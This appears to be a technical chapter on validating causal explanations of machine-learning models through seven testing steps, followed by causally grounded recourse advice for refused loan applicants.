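Checking a causal reading of an explanation takes up to seven steps. The early steps mostly take little effort, and an explanation that fails them is rarely worth testing further. All seven apply to claims about the model or its parts. A claim about repayment also needs evidence about borrowers, even if the explanation passes every step.

### Step 1: Try the method on a randomised network

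A negative control is a case where a sound method should find nothing. For explanation methods, the usual control is a network with random parameters. If the explanation looks the same for the random and trained networks, it is not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran this control on image classifiers by replacing the parameters with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back until no trained parameters remained. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, stayed the same. In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Its maps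 looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without a trained model.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison counted the signs of the pixel scores. Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs, so the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero. But the correlation stayed high when the signs were ignored. The bird in the photograph was also still visible in the map, because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily mistake the randomised network's map for a real explanation.

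A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the outcome also depends on the task. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and gave maps that differed from a random network's. Failing the control therefore shows that a map is uninformative on that task, but the method may still be useful on others. A map that passes depends on the parameters in some way, but the explanation it gives could still be wrong.

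Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later applied the same control to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models and on randomised copies of those models. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and they scored each description by how well it identified the tokens that activated the feature. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A version that received random noise in place of words scored close to chance.

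A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that a network learned the feature. Random networks may score well because they still pass on which word they received, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few. The interpretability scores also separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models.

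Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. These controls scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of targeted changes to the model's output, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. One of the three controls left some room for learning, because each feature's direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. Even so, success at editing a model's output does not show that an autoencoder has found the units the model uses.

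### Step 2: Predict new interventions

A causal explanation implies what will happen when something changes, so we can test it on changes that played no part in building it. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called infidelity, which does this for attributions that give each feature a weight. If φ is the list of weights and I is the amount by which we lower each feature, then

infidelity = average of [I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]².

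The first term is the change the explanation predicts, and the rest is the actual change. The bank's score is income + 2 × savings, so weights of 1 and 2 predict every change exactly. An explanation with weights of 1 and 1 predicts that lowering savings by 5 will lower the score by 5. The score actually falls by 10, so the squared error is 25.

For any collection of changes, a standard formula gives the weights with the lowest infidelity. A method that fits its weights to those same changes is bound to score well, so the test has to use different changes, preferably of a different kind. Suppose the bank's model ignores any savings above 25. An explanation based on small changes around our applicant's savings of 15 gives each extra unit a weight of 2 points. It predicts that raising savings to 40 would add 50 points, but the actual increase is only 20.

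The explanation should also beat a trivial prediction. If 90% of the test changes leave the decision as it was, "nothing will change" is right 90% of the time, and an explanation that is right 91% of the time adds little. (The tests that compare influence with mention guard against another trivial strategy, which is to name everything.)

Passing the test supports an explanation for the kinds of change tested. But it can't distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions, such as the two bank programs that gave every applicant the same decision by different steps. An explanation that fails is either wrong or true over a narrower range than stated. The pattern of errors often shows which. In the example above, errors appear only when savings exceed 25.

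### Step 3: Test necessity and sufficiency

The deletion test for saliency maps can mislead on any image, not only those with several sufficient patches, because the network was probably never trained on photographs with holes in them. Its confidence may fall because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because the missing pixels mattered.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

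1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels in every image.
2. Blank out the top-ranked share, say 10%, in both the training and the test images.
3. Train new networks on the altered images, five times for each setting.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after the same number of pixels were blanked out at random.

The new networks were trained on images with holes, so holes are no longer unfamiliar to them. If accuracy falls much more than it does after random removal, the removed pixels contained information that the remaining pixels didn't. If it doesn't, the removed pixels may have been uninformative, or other pixels may have carried the same information. According to the paper, accuracy may not drop until every redundant copy of the information is gone.

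Retraining solves one problem, but the accuracy it measures belongs to a different network. Suppose that savings are exactly half of income in all the bank's records, and that its model uses only savings. A correct explanation ranks savings first. After we remove savings and retrain, the new model uses income and predicts just as well, so the correct explanation scores poorly. ROAR measures what the data contain, which is useful for choosing variables but doesn't test a claim about the original model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that ROAR persistently favours blurry maps.

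For a claim about an existing model, it is safer to keep the model unchanged and make the removals realistic, for example by substituting values from other real cases. The test should then run in both directions, as denoising and noising do for network components.

| | Keeping only these parts preserves the behaviour | Keeping only these parts does not |
|---|---|---|
| Removing them breaks the behaviour | They are sufficient and necessary under the tested conditions | They are needed, but so is something else |
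| Removing them does not break it | They are sufficient, but there is another route | No support, although they may belong to a larger set of causes |

### Step 4: Try the method where the answer is known

Nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary network, so a method that gives a wrong one may go unnoticed. One solution is to build a network whose workings are known. A compiler can turn a short program into the parameters of a transformer, and researchers can then check whether a method recovers the program's steps. Compiled networks tend to be tidier than trained ones, however, so success on them is a minimum requirement. (LIBERTy applies the same idea to the effects of concepts in text.)

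Korznikov and colleagues tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations, each built from about 20 of 3,200 known features. When every feature was equally common, one kind of autoencoder found 99.9% of the features, while another found only 3 features. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to happen in real models, the kind that had found 99.9% found 43%, and the other three found only 7% to 9%. Yet in this case all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, so good reconstruction didn't show that an autoencoder had found the right features. The artificial activations were sparse sums of features, but the activations in language models may not be.

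The main shared test for methods that study the internals of language models is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, introduced with colleagues. It covers four tasks and five models and has two tracks. The circuit track tests how well a method finds the components and connections that matter for a task. Let F(k) be the share of the full model's performance that a circuit reproduces when it contains a proportion k of the connections. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives the two scores as

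CPR = ∫₀¹ F(k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − F(k)| dk.

A high CPR means the circuits perform the task well, and a low CMD means they match the full model. Suppose a method's circuits achieve 80% of the full model's performance at half of the circuit sizes and 120% at the other half. The CPR is 1.0, which looks perfect, but the CMD is 0.2 because outperforming the model also counts as a mismatch.

The other track uses interchange interventions to test how well a method locates a variable from a known algorithm.

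| | Circuit track | Causal variable track |
|---|---|---|
| Original results (April 2025) | Attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to mask did best | Distributed alignment search did best; sparse autoencoder features were no better than single neurons |
| Shared task (late 2025) | Combining several methods helped, as did dropping components with unstable effects | Non-linear methods brought substantial improvements |
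| January 2026 | An attribution method called RelP had the best CMD in three of five tests on Llama 3.1 and came second in two | |

The middle row comes from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), reports that combining several methods gave the best scores on both circuit measures. RelP was compared only with the methods in the original paper, so its results don't show that it would beat that entry.

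Progress on the causal variable track is hard to interpret because a higher score from a non-linear method may reflect the method's own flexibility. Sutter and colleagues showed that flexible non-linear maps can align an algorithm even with an untrained network. CPR and CMD both compare a circuit with the full model rather than with a known correct circuit, so a good score shows only that a method finds circuits that work. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks tested only whether methods find the right components, and proposes a benchmark for describing what those components do.

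### Step 5: Compare rival explanations of equal size

An explanation's score means little until we know what other explanations of the same size would score. Méloux and colleagues could count all the competing explanations in tiny networks, but nobody can do that in a large one. We can instead compare the explanation with random sets of the same size, with the result of a different search method, and with the best set that leaves out the explanation's most important parts.

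Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, made the comparison with random sets for a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each reduced version of the network cut one layer from 512 neurons to 256 by keeping some neurons or merging them. The test swapped activations between pairs of images in both the original and the reduced network, with a 10% chance of swapping each unit, and measured how often the two networks gave the same answer.

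| How the 256 units were chosen | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Neurons whose activations varied most | 0.990 |
| Neurons merged with a learned formula | 0.984 |
| Neurons picked at random | 0.954 |

A random half of the neurons achieves agreement of 0.95 on this test, so that score is less impressive than it looks by itself. Asiaee also tested circuits for the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 small. A circuit of 3 attention heads recovered 0.964 of the normal behaviour on average, and one of 13 heads recovered 0.972. The circuits differ in size, so the comparison is not like for like, but it shows that the larger circuit's high score is little evidence that the other ten heads matter.

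If an explanation does better than random sets of parts, its selection of parts is meaningful. If it also does better than the best rivals anyone can find, it is the best explanation available, but that doesn't prove it is the only one. If a rival does equally well, the claim must be limited to what the two explanations have in common.

### Step 6: Calculate the uncertainty

Any test uses a limited number of interventions, so its result only estimates the average over all the interventions the claim covers. Suppose the bank now uses a larger network, and an auditor claims that 12 of its neurons carry the effect of savings. She runs 1,000 interventions, each of which sets those neurons to the values they take when the savings field contains a different figure. She scores each intervention from 0 to 1 by how much of the expected change in the credit score it produces, and the mean is 0.93.

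Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error for the mean of n independent scores between 0 and 1:

margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the margin is √(3.689/2,000), or about 0.043. The true mean could therefore be anywhere from 0.887 to 0.973, and the auditor hasn't established that it is at least 0.90. If the mean stayed at 0.93, she would need a margin of 0.03, which takes 3.689/(2 × 0.03²), or about 2,050 interventions.

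The Hoeffding margin is cautious because it allows for the widest possible spread of scores, and scores that average 0.93 can't vary that much. If every score were either 0 or 1, an exact binomial interval for 930 successes in 1,000 would start at about 0.91, which is enough to establish the claim. The auditor may use any valid interval, as long as she chooses it before seeing the results. Both intervals are valid only if the tests are independent. She would learn much less about applicants in general from a thousand interventions on the same 20 applicants.

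She also has to choose the number of interventions in advance. A 95% interval has up to a 5% chance of missing the true mean at one planned check. If she checks after every 100 interventions and stops as soon as the result is good enough, each check is another chance to get a good result by luck. With 20 independent checks at 5% each, the chance of at least one error would be 64%. Her checks aren't independent, because each one includes the data from earlier checks, so the real figure is lower, but the 5% limit no longer holds.

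Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF) repairs this with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with 95% probability. The simplest version divides the 5% among all possible stopping points. The interval after n tests may use only

δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²),

and these amounts add up to δ however long the test runs. The auditor can then look as often as she likes, but she pays for it with wider margins. After 1,000 interventions the margin is 0.095 instead of 0.043, and reaching 0.03 takes about 12,800 interventions instead of 2,050.

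A more efficient version works like a series of bets. For each possible value of the true mean, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20. CIF rules out a value once the gambler betting against it reaches 20 units. When the scores vary little, CIF rules out wrong values quickly. The table shows how many interventions Asiaee needed to certify various claims.

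| Explanation | Estimate | Claim | Simple version | Betting version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 circuit, 3 heads | 0.964 | At least 0.90 | More than 2,000 | 110 |
| GPT-2 circuit, 13 heads | 0.972 | At least 0.90 | 1,875 | 102 |
| GPT-2 circuit, 13 heads | 0.972 | At least 0.95 | More than 2,000 | 357 |
| Digit network, 256 most variable neurons | 0.990 | At least 0.90 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Digit network, 256 merged units | 0.984 | At least 0.95 | 9,849 | 342 |

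CIF also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. If they run one kind of test three times as often as the claim implies, each result from that test gets a third of the usual weight, which keeps the average correct. Concentrating on likely failures wasn't faster in Asiaee's experiments, though. Over five runs, ordinary random sampling had the lowest median number of interventions, both for certifying a good explanation (1,217, against 3,800 for a sampler that learned from past failures) and for ruling out a bad one (88 against 118).

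Searching through many candidates creates a problem similar to that of repeated checking. If a researcher tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and reports the best, some heads will look good by luck. Dividing δ by 144 corrects for this. With 1,000 interventions per head, the correction raises the ordinary Hoeffding margin from 0.043 to 0.066.

Asiaee states that CIF certifies an estimate, not its interpretation. More interventions would make the GPT-2 figures more precise but would not show that the 13 heads are the only circuit.

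### Step 7: Vary the interventions and the assumptions

The mean score depends on which interventions the researcher runs. When Asiaee raised the chance of swapping each unit in the digit network from 10% to 50%, agreement fell from 0.990 to 0.689 for the most variable neurons and from 0.984 to 0.559 for the merged ones. At 50%, none of the reduced networks reached 0.90. Three measures of disagreement gave indistinguishable results with mild swaps, but with severe swaps, two of them gave 0.674 and 0.578 for the same explanation, and their confidence intervals didn't overlap.

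A causal claim can cover only the range of interventions under which the result holds, and it should be explicitly limited to mild interventions if the result holds only for those. An explanation that fails under severe swaps may still be right about normal behaviour, because mixing half the activations of two images may put the network into a state it never reaches without intervention.

Some assumptions can't be tested by changing a setting. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists the assumptions that common results depend on.

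| Method | Usual evidence | Assumption it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Size of the patch's effect | The patch didn't work through a dormant or parallel route, and the circuit includes every relevant route |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder | Change in behaviour | The internal features are the network's own basic units |
| Distributed alignment search | Interchange intervention accuracy | The search found a real match and not a spurious one |
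| Removing a decoded concept | Change in behaviour | The concept was located in the part removed, and the removal was complete |

Researchers can still partly test these assumptions. Divergence detectors catch some patches that work through an abnormal route. Researchers can also train autoencoders of different sizes and compare their features. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study that did this and found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one, which counts against treating either set of features as the network's basic units.

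### How often papers state their assumptions

Lin and Liu also checked whether research papers disclose such assumptions. One person read ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and related methods. None had a section devoted to the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed some of them. By the audit's standards, none included a full test that could have refuted its causal claim, though three included a partial one. Five treated a validation score, such as the size of an ablation effect, as if it established the causal claim, and three more did so with caveats.

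Two people then coded 30 papers independently. They again found no dedicated sections and judged that 19 to 26 papers used a validation score in place of an argument, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements. In the table, a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of causal claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
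| Does the paper state its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it include a test that could refute the claim? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does it substitute a validation score? | 77% | 0.43 |

The larger sample adds less than it seems to, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract would seldom mention a section on assumptions even if the paper had one, so a finding of zero in 30 was almost guaranteed. Lin and Liu suggest that the low agreement on assumptions strengthens their case because it shows how unclear current papers are, but an unclear coding scheme would also produce low agreement. They picked the ten papers deliberately and don't claim to have measured how common the problem is. Lin and Liu still provide good evidence that several influential papers left important assumptions implicit.

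That is enough to justify the rule they propose, which costs little to follow. A paper should:

1. state in the abstract whether its claim is causal or only about association;
2. name the strategy that supports a causal claim;
3. list its assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each;
4. test each core assumption, show what happens if it is false, or state what finding would count against it;
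5. discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate. Asiaee's shorter checklist is harder to satisfy with stock phrases because it requires specific facts: the population of inputs, how interventions were chosen, the score, and an interval that allows for early stopping and multiple comparisons.

### A worked verdict

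The auditor from step 6 writes in her report, "These 12 neurons are how the bank's network takes savings into account." Her full claim is that, among the bank's past applicants, changing the savings field affects the credit score only through these neurons. The results below are invented.

| Step | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Randomised network | The same search finds 12 neurons with a mean score of 0.20, against 0.93 in the real network | The search alone doesn't produce the high score |
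| 2. New interventions | She chose the neurons using changes in savings of up to 10. For changes of 20 to 40, the mean is 0.91 | The result extends to larger changes |
| 3. Necessity | When she holds the neurons at their original values and changes the savings field, 45% of the effect remains | Savings also affect the score by another route |
| 4. Known answer | In 20 compiled networks, the search finds the right neurons 17 times | The method usually works on simple networks |
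| 5. Rivals | A different search finds 12 neurons, 9 of them new, with a mean of 0.92 | These neurons aren't the only set that works |
| 6. Uncertainty | 1,000 interventions, fixed in advance, give 0.887 to 0.973 | "At least 0.88" is established, but "at least 0.90" isn't |
| 7. Other interventions | When the neurons' new values come from applicants with different incomes, the mean falls to 0.70 | The result holds only when income stays the same |

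The claim fails as written. Step 3 rules out that savings act only through these neurons, and step 5 rules out any claim to have found the only mechanism. Running more interventions would not fix either problem, because neither is due to a small sample.

She can replace it with a claim that the evidence supports: "For past applicants, setting these 12 neurons to the values they would take with different savings and the same income produces, on average, at least 88% of the change in score that the different savings would produce. Other neurons can do the same." This is enough for an engineer who wants to adjust the network's response to savings, but not for one who plans to disable the 12 neurons to stop the network from using savings, since nearly half of the effect would remain.

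## Advising a person how to change the decision

Researchers use the term recourse for actions that would turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. A counterfactual explanation describes an application that would have succeeded, so refused applicants easily read it as advice. But an applicant has to change her actual circumstances, and changing one often changes others, so she can't edit the fields of her form one at a time.

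### From a different application to an action

Our loan applicant has an income of 30 and savings of 15. Her score, income + 2 × savings, is 60, and she needs 70. If her savings stayed at 15, her income would have to rise by 10, to 40. But her savings depend on her income. They equal half of it plus a personal remainder, which for her is 0. An income rise of 5 is therefore enough, because it also raises her savings to 17.5, which makes her score 35 + 2 × 17.5 = 70.

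*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives a similar example. A lender adds an applicant's salary to five times her bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. She earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The nearest successful applications have a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so raising hers to $85,000 would also add $3,000 to her balance, and she would qualify. Karimi and colleagues therefore propose that advisers look for the intervention that takes the least effort, instead of the nearest successful application.

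Ignoring such effects can also make the advice too weak. In an example from *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026), a lender approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5. If her spending stayed the same, 0.5 more income would be enough. If each extra unit of income raises her spending by α, she needs 0.5/(1 − α) more, which is 1 when α is 0.5. When α is 1 or more, no pay rise is enough.

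Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual explanation will, in general, produce the application it describes only if those features don't affect any others. In the loan example, advice to add 5 to savings meets this condition, but advice to raise income to 40 doesn't, because income also affects savings. To follow the income advice exactly, our applicant would have to earn 10 more and also stop her savings from growing, which would take effort and lower her score.

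### Working out the advice for one person

Predicting what an action will do for a particular person takes the three steps of Pearl's method for counterfactuals, which researchers call abduction, action and prediction. Take a second applicant, with an income of 30 and savings of 10:

1. Abduction: infer the unobserved part of her situation. Her remainder is 10 − 30/2 = −5.
2. Action: replace the rule for income with the new value, do(income = 40).
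3. Prediction: calculate the rest. Her savings become 40/2 − 5 = 15, and her score is 40 + 2 × 15 = 70.

She needs 10 more income, twice as much as the first applicant, because she saves less at any given income.

These steps require the equations. A lender who knows only the causal graph (which variables affect which) can still estimate the average result for a group of similar people if there are no hidden common causes. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, explain why the group must be defined only by features that the action does not change. A pay rise changes savings, so people who have savings of 10 after a pay rise aren't the same group as people who had savings of 10 before it.

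If the average remainder is 0, the group estimate is that an income of 35 leads to savings of 17.5 and approval. Following that advice would get the first applicant approved, but the second would end up with savings of 12.5 and a score of 60, and the bank would refuse her again.

### Approval without improvement

The table shows what would happen if the first applicant followed three pieces of advice.

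| Advice | Her finances afterwards | Score | Bank's decision | Does she repay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income to 40 | Income 40, savings 20 | 80 | Approval | Yes |
| Raise income to 35 | Income 35, savings 17.5 | 70 | Approval | Yes |
| Add 5 to savings | Income 30, savings 20 | 70 | Approval | No |

She needs an income of 35 to repay the loan, so the third piece of advice gets her a loan that she will default on. König and colleagues call a reversal of the model's decision "acceptance" and a change in the real outcome "improvement". In their example, a hospital uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor with a cough could take cough drops and get in, but would be just as infectious.

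Causal knowledge about the features alone doesn't prevent this. Karimi and colleagues' method looks for the cheapest action that changes the prediction, and for our applicant that could well be a gift from a relative. König and colleagues instead look for the cheapest action that satisfies

P(good outcome afterwards | do(action), what we know about the person) ≥ a chosen confidence level.

Only actions on causes of the outcome can satisfy this for someone who would otherwise default. In the loan example, that means income.

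Their argument for the change concerns both the lender and the applicant. If a bank guarantees approval to anyone who adds 5 to her savings, it commits to lending to people it could know will default. If it gives no guarantee, applicants may save the extra amount and then find that the model has changed. Any accurate model will give a better prediction for an applicant who has really become more likely to repay. A bank could also redesign the model to ignore features that people can manipulate, but such features are often good predictors. Our bank, for example, uses savings because they reveal misreported incomes.

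Improvement doesn't always lead to acceptance. With an income of 35, the second applicant would repay, but her score of 60 is too low. König and colleagues think the lender should still give good advice even if its model would reject the improved applicant. They propose judging her new application with the causal knowledge that produced the advice, including her record from before she acted. For group-level advice, they find that an ideal ordinary model is sufficient. The individual version is fair to the applicant, but it requires the lender to use a second decision rule for people who have followed its advice.

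Improvement-focused advice is also a poor substitute for an explanation. It would tell our applicant to raise her income but would not mention her savings, even though they lowered her score. König and colleagues accept this, because they distinguish recourse from contesting a decision. Someone who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what the model relied on.

### When the lender refits its model

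Advice can stop working because people follow it. Suppose 100 past applicants reported an income of 30 and had savings of 20. Ninety of them actually earned 40, having left a second job off the form, and they repaid. The bank now advises refused applicants to add to their savings. Two hundred people who earn only 30 borrow from relatives to bring their savings to 20, reapply and default. Now only 90 of the 300 people with these figures have repaid, or 30%. A model refitted to the new data will refuse everyone with these figures, including people with second jobs who would have repaid.

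König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, study this problem. They call advice performatively valid if people who follow it and satisfy the original model also satisfy the best model refitted on data that includes them. Their main theorem concerns effect variables, which are features that the predicted outcome itself influences. For example, a company that wants to hire good programmers may look at activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Skill leads to activity, but a tool that posts automatic daily updates raises activity without adding skill. If there are no hidden common causes, the theorem leaves only two ways for advice to become invalid:

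- the advice is to change an effect variable;
- the original decision, or the choice of advice, depended on an effect variable.

(The loan example falls outside the theorem because true income is a hidden common cause, but the mechanism is much the same.)

The second route can invalidate even advice to change a real cause. In one example, half the applicants have a degree, and an unobserved trait, autonomy, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but those without one are active only if they are qualified. At first the company accepts everyone who is active, because its threshold is a 50% chance of being qualified and 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified.

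The people the model refuses have no degree and an autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they all get degrees, only those above 0.45 become qualified, which is 0.10/0.55, or 18%, of them. Their records look the same as any other graduate's. When they supply a fifth of the new training data, the qualified share of active graduates falls to about 43%, and the refitted model refuses them all. A company that required a high probability of improvement would not have advised getting a degree, because the degree qualified fewer than one in five.

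König, Fokkema and colleagues also prove that advice to change only the causes of an outcome stays valid in two fairly common situations. In one, the unobserved influences on the outcome are drawn afresh each time. In the other, a person's records before and after the change give the same information about those influences, as in linear models with additive noise.

The researchers then compared the methods in simulations. In one based on data about first-year college grades, refitting the model cut the acceptance rate by nearly 80% for people who had followed counterfactual explanations or Karimi and colleagues' causal advice, but didn't change it for people who had followed improvement-focused advice. The first two methods recommended changing the effect variable because the researchers had made it easier to change. The result therefore illustrates how badly such advice can fail, but it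 doesn't measure how often lenders give it.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, change the model as well as the advice. Their example of gaming is opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. In their framework, each person receives the advice that raises her score most after subtracting the cost. For a single feature with weight w in the score and a cost of c × a²/κ for a change of size a, the best change is

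a = κw/(2c).

Doubling a feature's weight therefore doubles the change people make to it. The lender retrains on the results, gives new advice and repeats the process. Avasarala and colleagues prove that if κ is small enough, this process settles on a stable model, one that further retraining would reproduce. κ is small enough when changes are costly enough to keep people's responses modest. The proof assumes linear scores, linear causal effects and quadratic costs.

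In experiments on credit data, models that took causal effects into account gave people less incentive to manipulate non-causal features. But the advice is still chosen to improve the score, so it can recommend gaming wherever that would work. For a promise to an individual applicant, it is safer to require directly that the advice improve the actual outcome.

### Delays and changed circumstances

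Even if the lender doesn't change its model, economic conditions may change before the applicant has finished following the advice. If rents rise while our first applicant looks for a better job, people may start saving 40% of their income instead of half. An income of 35 would then lead to savings of 14 and a score of 63.

In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) analyse this case by keeping the model fixed and letting people's features follow a trend. In their simulations, both causal and non-causal advice failed more often as the trend grew stronger, even when the method was designed to tolerate uncertainty about the person's features. They also prove that nobody can calculate the best individual advice for a future date unless the world is fully deterministic, because current data don't reveal future random influences. A lender can allow for the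 trend when advising a group of similar people, but only with a good forecast of it.

Plečko and colleagues make a related objection to the three-step calculation itself, which holds a person's unobserved circumstances fixed. A student's exam score is

office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep,

where office hours counts 1 if she attended them and 0 if she didn't, and the pass mark is 1. She didn't attend, and she scored 0. If everything else stayed the same, attending would give her exactly 1, so the standard calculation predicts a pass. But she will take the exam again on another day, after different nights' sleep. If only her ability stays the same and the rest varies as it does for other students, her chance of passing is 50%, given what the university can observe. If it somehow knew that her ability was 1, on a scale where the average is 0, the chance would be about 92%. (The paper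 gives 76%, but its calculation counts ability once instead of twice.)

A lender should therefore attach a probability to its advice, even when it knows every equation in the causal model. Plečko and colleagues can estimate such probabilities from ordinary records if the changeable circumstances have the same distribution when the person applies again. That condition fails if, for instance, people do better on a test because they have taken it before.

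### Choosing which features to mention

Lenders often send refused applicants a list of the most important features, ranked with an attribution method such as SHAP or LIME. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) measured how often such lists include a feature the applicant could change to get approved, in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of feasible changes to it that would lead to approval, taking into account their known effects on other features.

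In one example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor applies for credit. The model would approve her with two loans or none but refuse her with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would get her approved whatever else she did, so that scores 1. Her age scores 0 because she can't change it.

Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public lending datasets and listed the top four features for each refused applicant. The table gives their results for logistic regression, a simple model, as shares of all refused applicants.

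| Dataset | Could succeed by changing one feature | SHAP list includes such a feature | LIME list includes such a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (5,842 people) | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| German credit (1,000 people) | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Give Me Credit (120,268 people) | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |

In the HELOC data, 77.3% of SHAP lists and 92.7% of LIME lists contained no feature that could reverse the decision by itself. No list of single features could have helped 59% of these applicants, so the attribution methods account for only part of these failures. Among the other 41%, SHAP listed a useful feature for a little over half and LIME for fewer than a fifth. Removing features that nobody can change, such as age, raised the share of SHAP lists with a useful feature only slightly, from 22.7% to 29.7%. Lists based on responsiveness scores contain only useful features by construction,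 but people whom no single change can help get no list.

In the HELOC data, 22.2% of refused applicants could not have gained approval through any feasible combination of changes. Cheon and colleagues use an invented dataset to explain how this arises. The most accurate model for that dataset refuses everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings. An explanation that listed savings would lead such a person to try to save more, which would not change the decision.

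Even a useful feature can mislead an applicant if the lender doesn't say how far and in which direction it must change. A more flexible model refused one applicant who was using 99% of her available credit. It would have approved her at 66%, refused her at 55%, and approved her again below about 50%. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only income change that would have led to approval was a drop of at least 581. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists for this model included a feature that could reverse the decision consistently beyond some threshold and in the direction people would expect.

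Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identify the assumptions behind advice on how to change a decision. The table pairs each assumption with a case in which it fails.

| Assumption | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|
| A change in a feature corresponds to a clear action | "Raise your income" could mean longer hours, a new job or a second one |
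| The training data show how changes in different features compare | Typical differences in income and savings look equal in size, but one takes years to close and the other a month |
| The features matter only for this decision | Longer hours leave an applicant no time to care for a parent |
| The model is stable over time | The bank refits it before she reapplies |
| The model is monotonic, so more of a good thing never hurts | Credit use of 66% is acceptable but 55% isn't |
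| The outcome is a simple yes or no | The bank approves the loan at a higher interest rate |

Barocas and colleagues also point out that whoever chooses the features to highlight has unchecked power over the applicant. A bank could truthfully tell our applicant to raise her savings, her income or both, and she may spend the next year following whichever advice it chooses to give.

Asking applicants what they can change would return some of that choice to them. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) propose that people mark the features they can't change and rank the rest by difficulty before the lender calculates any advice. In their simulations, ruling features out made the advice substantially less likely to succeed, because fewer options remained. Rankings lowered the success rate less, but they didn't stop the method from recommending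 the changes people least wanted to make. Including these constraints also revealed differences between social groups in how difficult recourse was, which a standard analysis had missed. The lower success rate is partly a more accurate measurement, because advice that a person can't follow wouldn't have helped her.

### If nobody knows the causal graph

The obvious objection to causal advice is that lenders rarely know the causal graph, let alone the equations. Researchers in the field largely agree. Plečko and colleagues think methods that need every equation are too demanding for most applications, and König, Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge that full causal knowledge is rare.

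More data may not be enough to predict how an action would affect a particular person. Plečko and colleagues describe two possible worlds in which a person can take some action and needs a result of at least 1 to be approved. Without the action, the result is u, a personal quantity that is equally likely to be positive or negative. With the action, the result is 1 + u in the first world and 1 − u in the second. Observations and experiments would give the same statistics in both worlds. But someone with u = 0.5 would get 1.5 and be approved in the first world, and get 0.5 and be rejected in the second.

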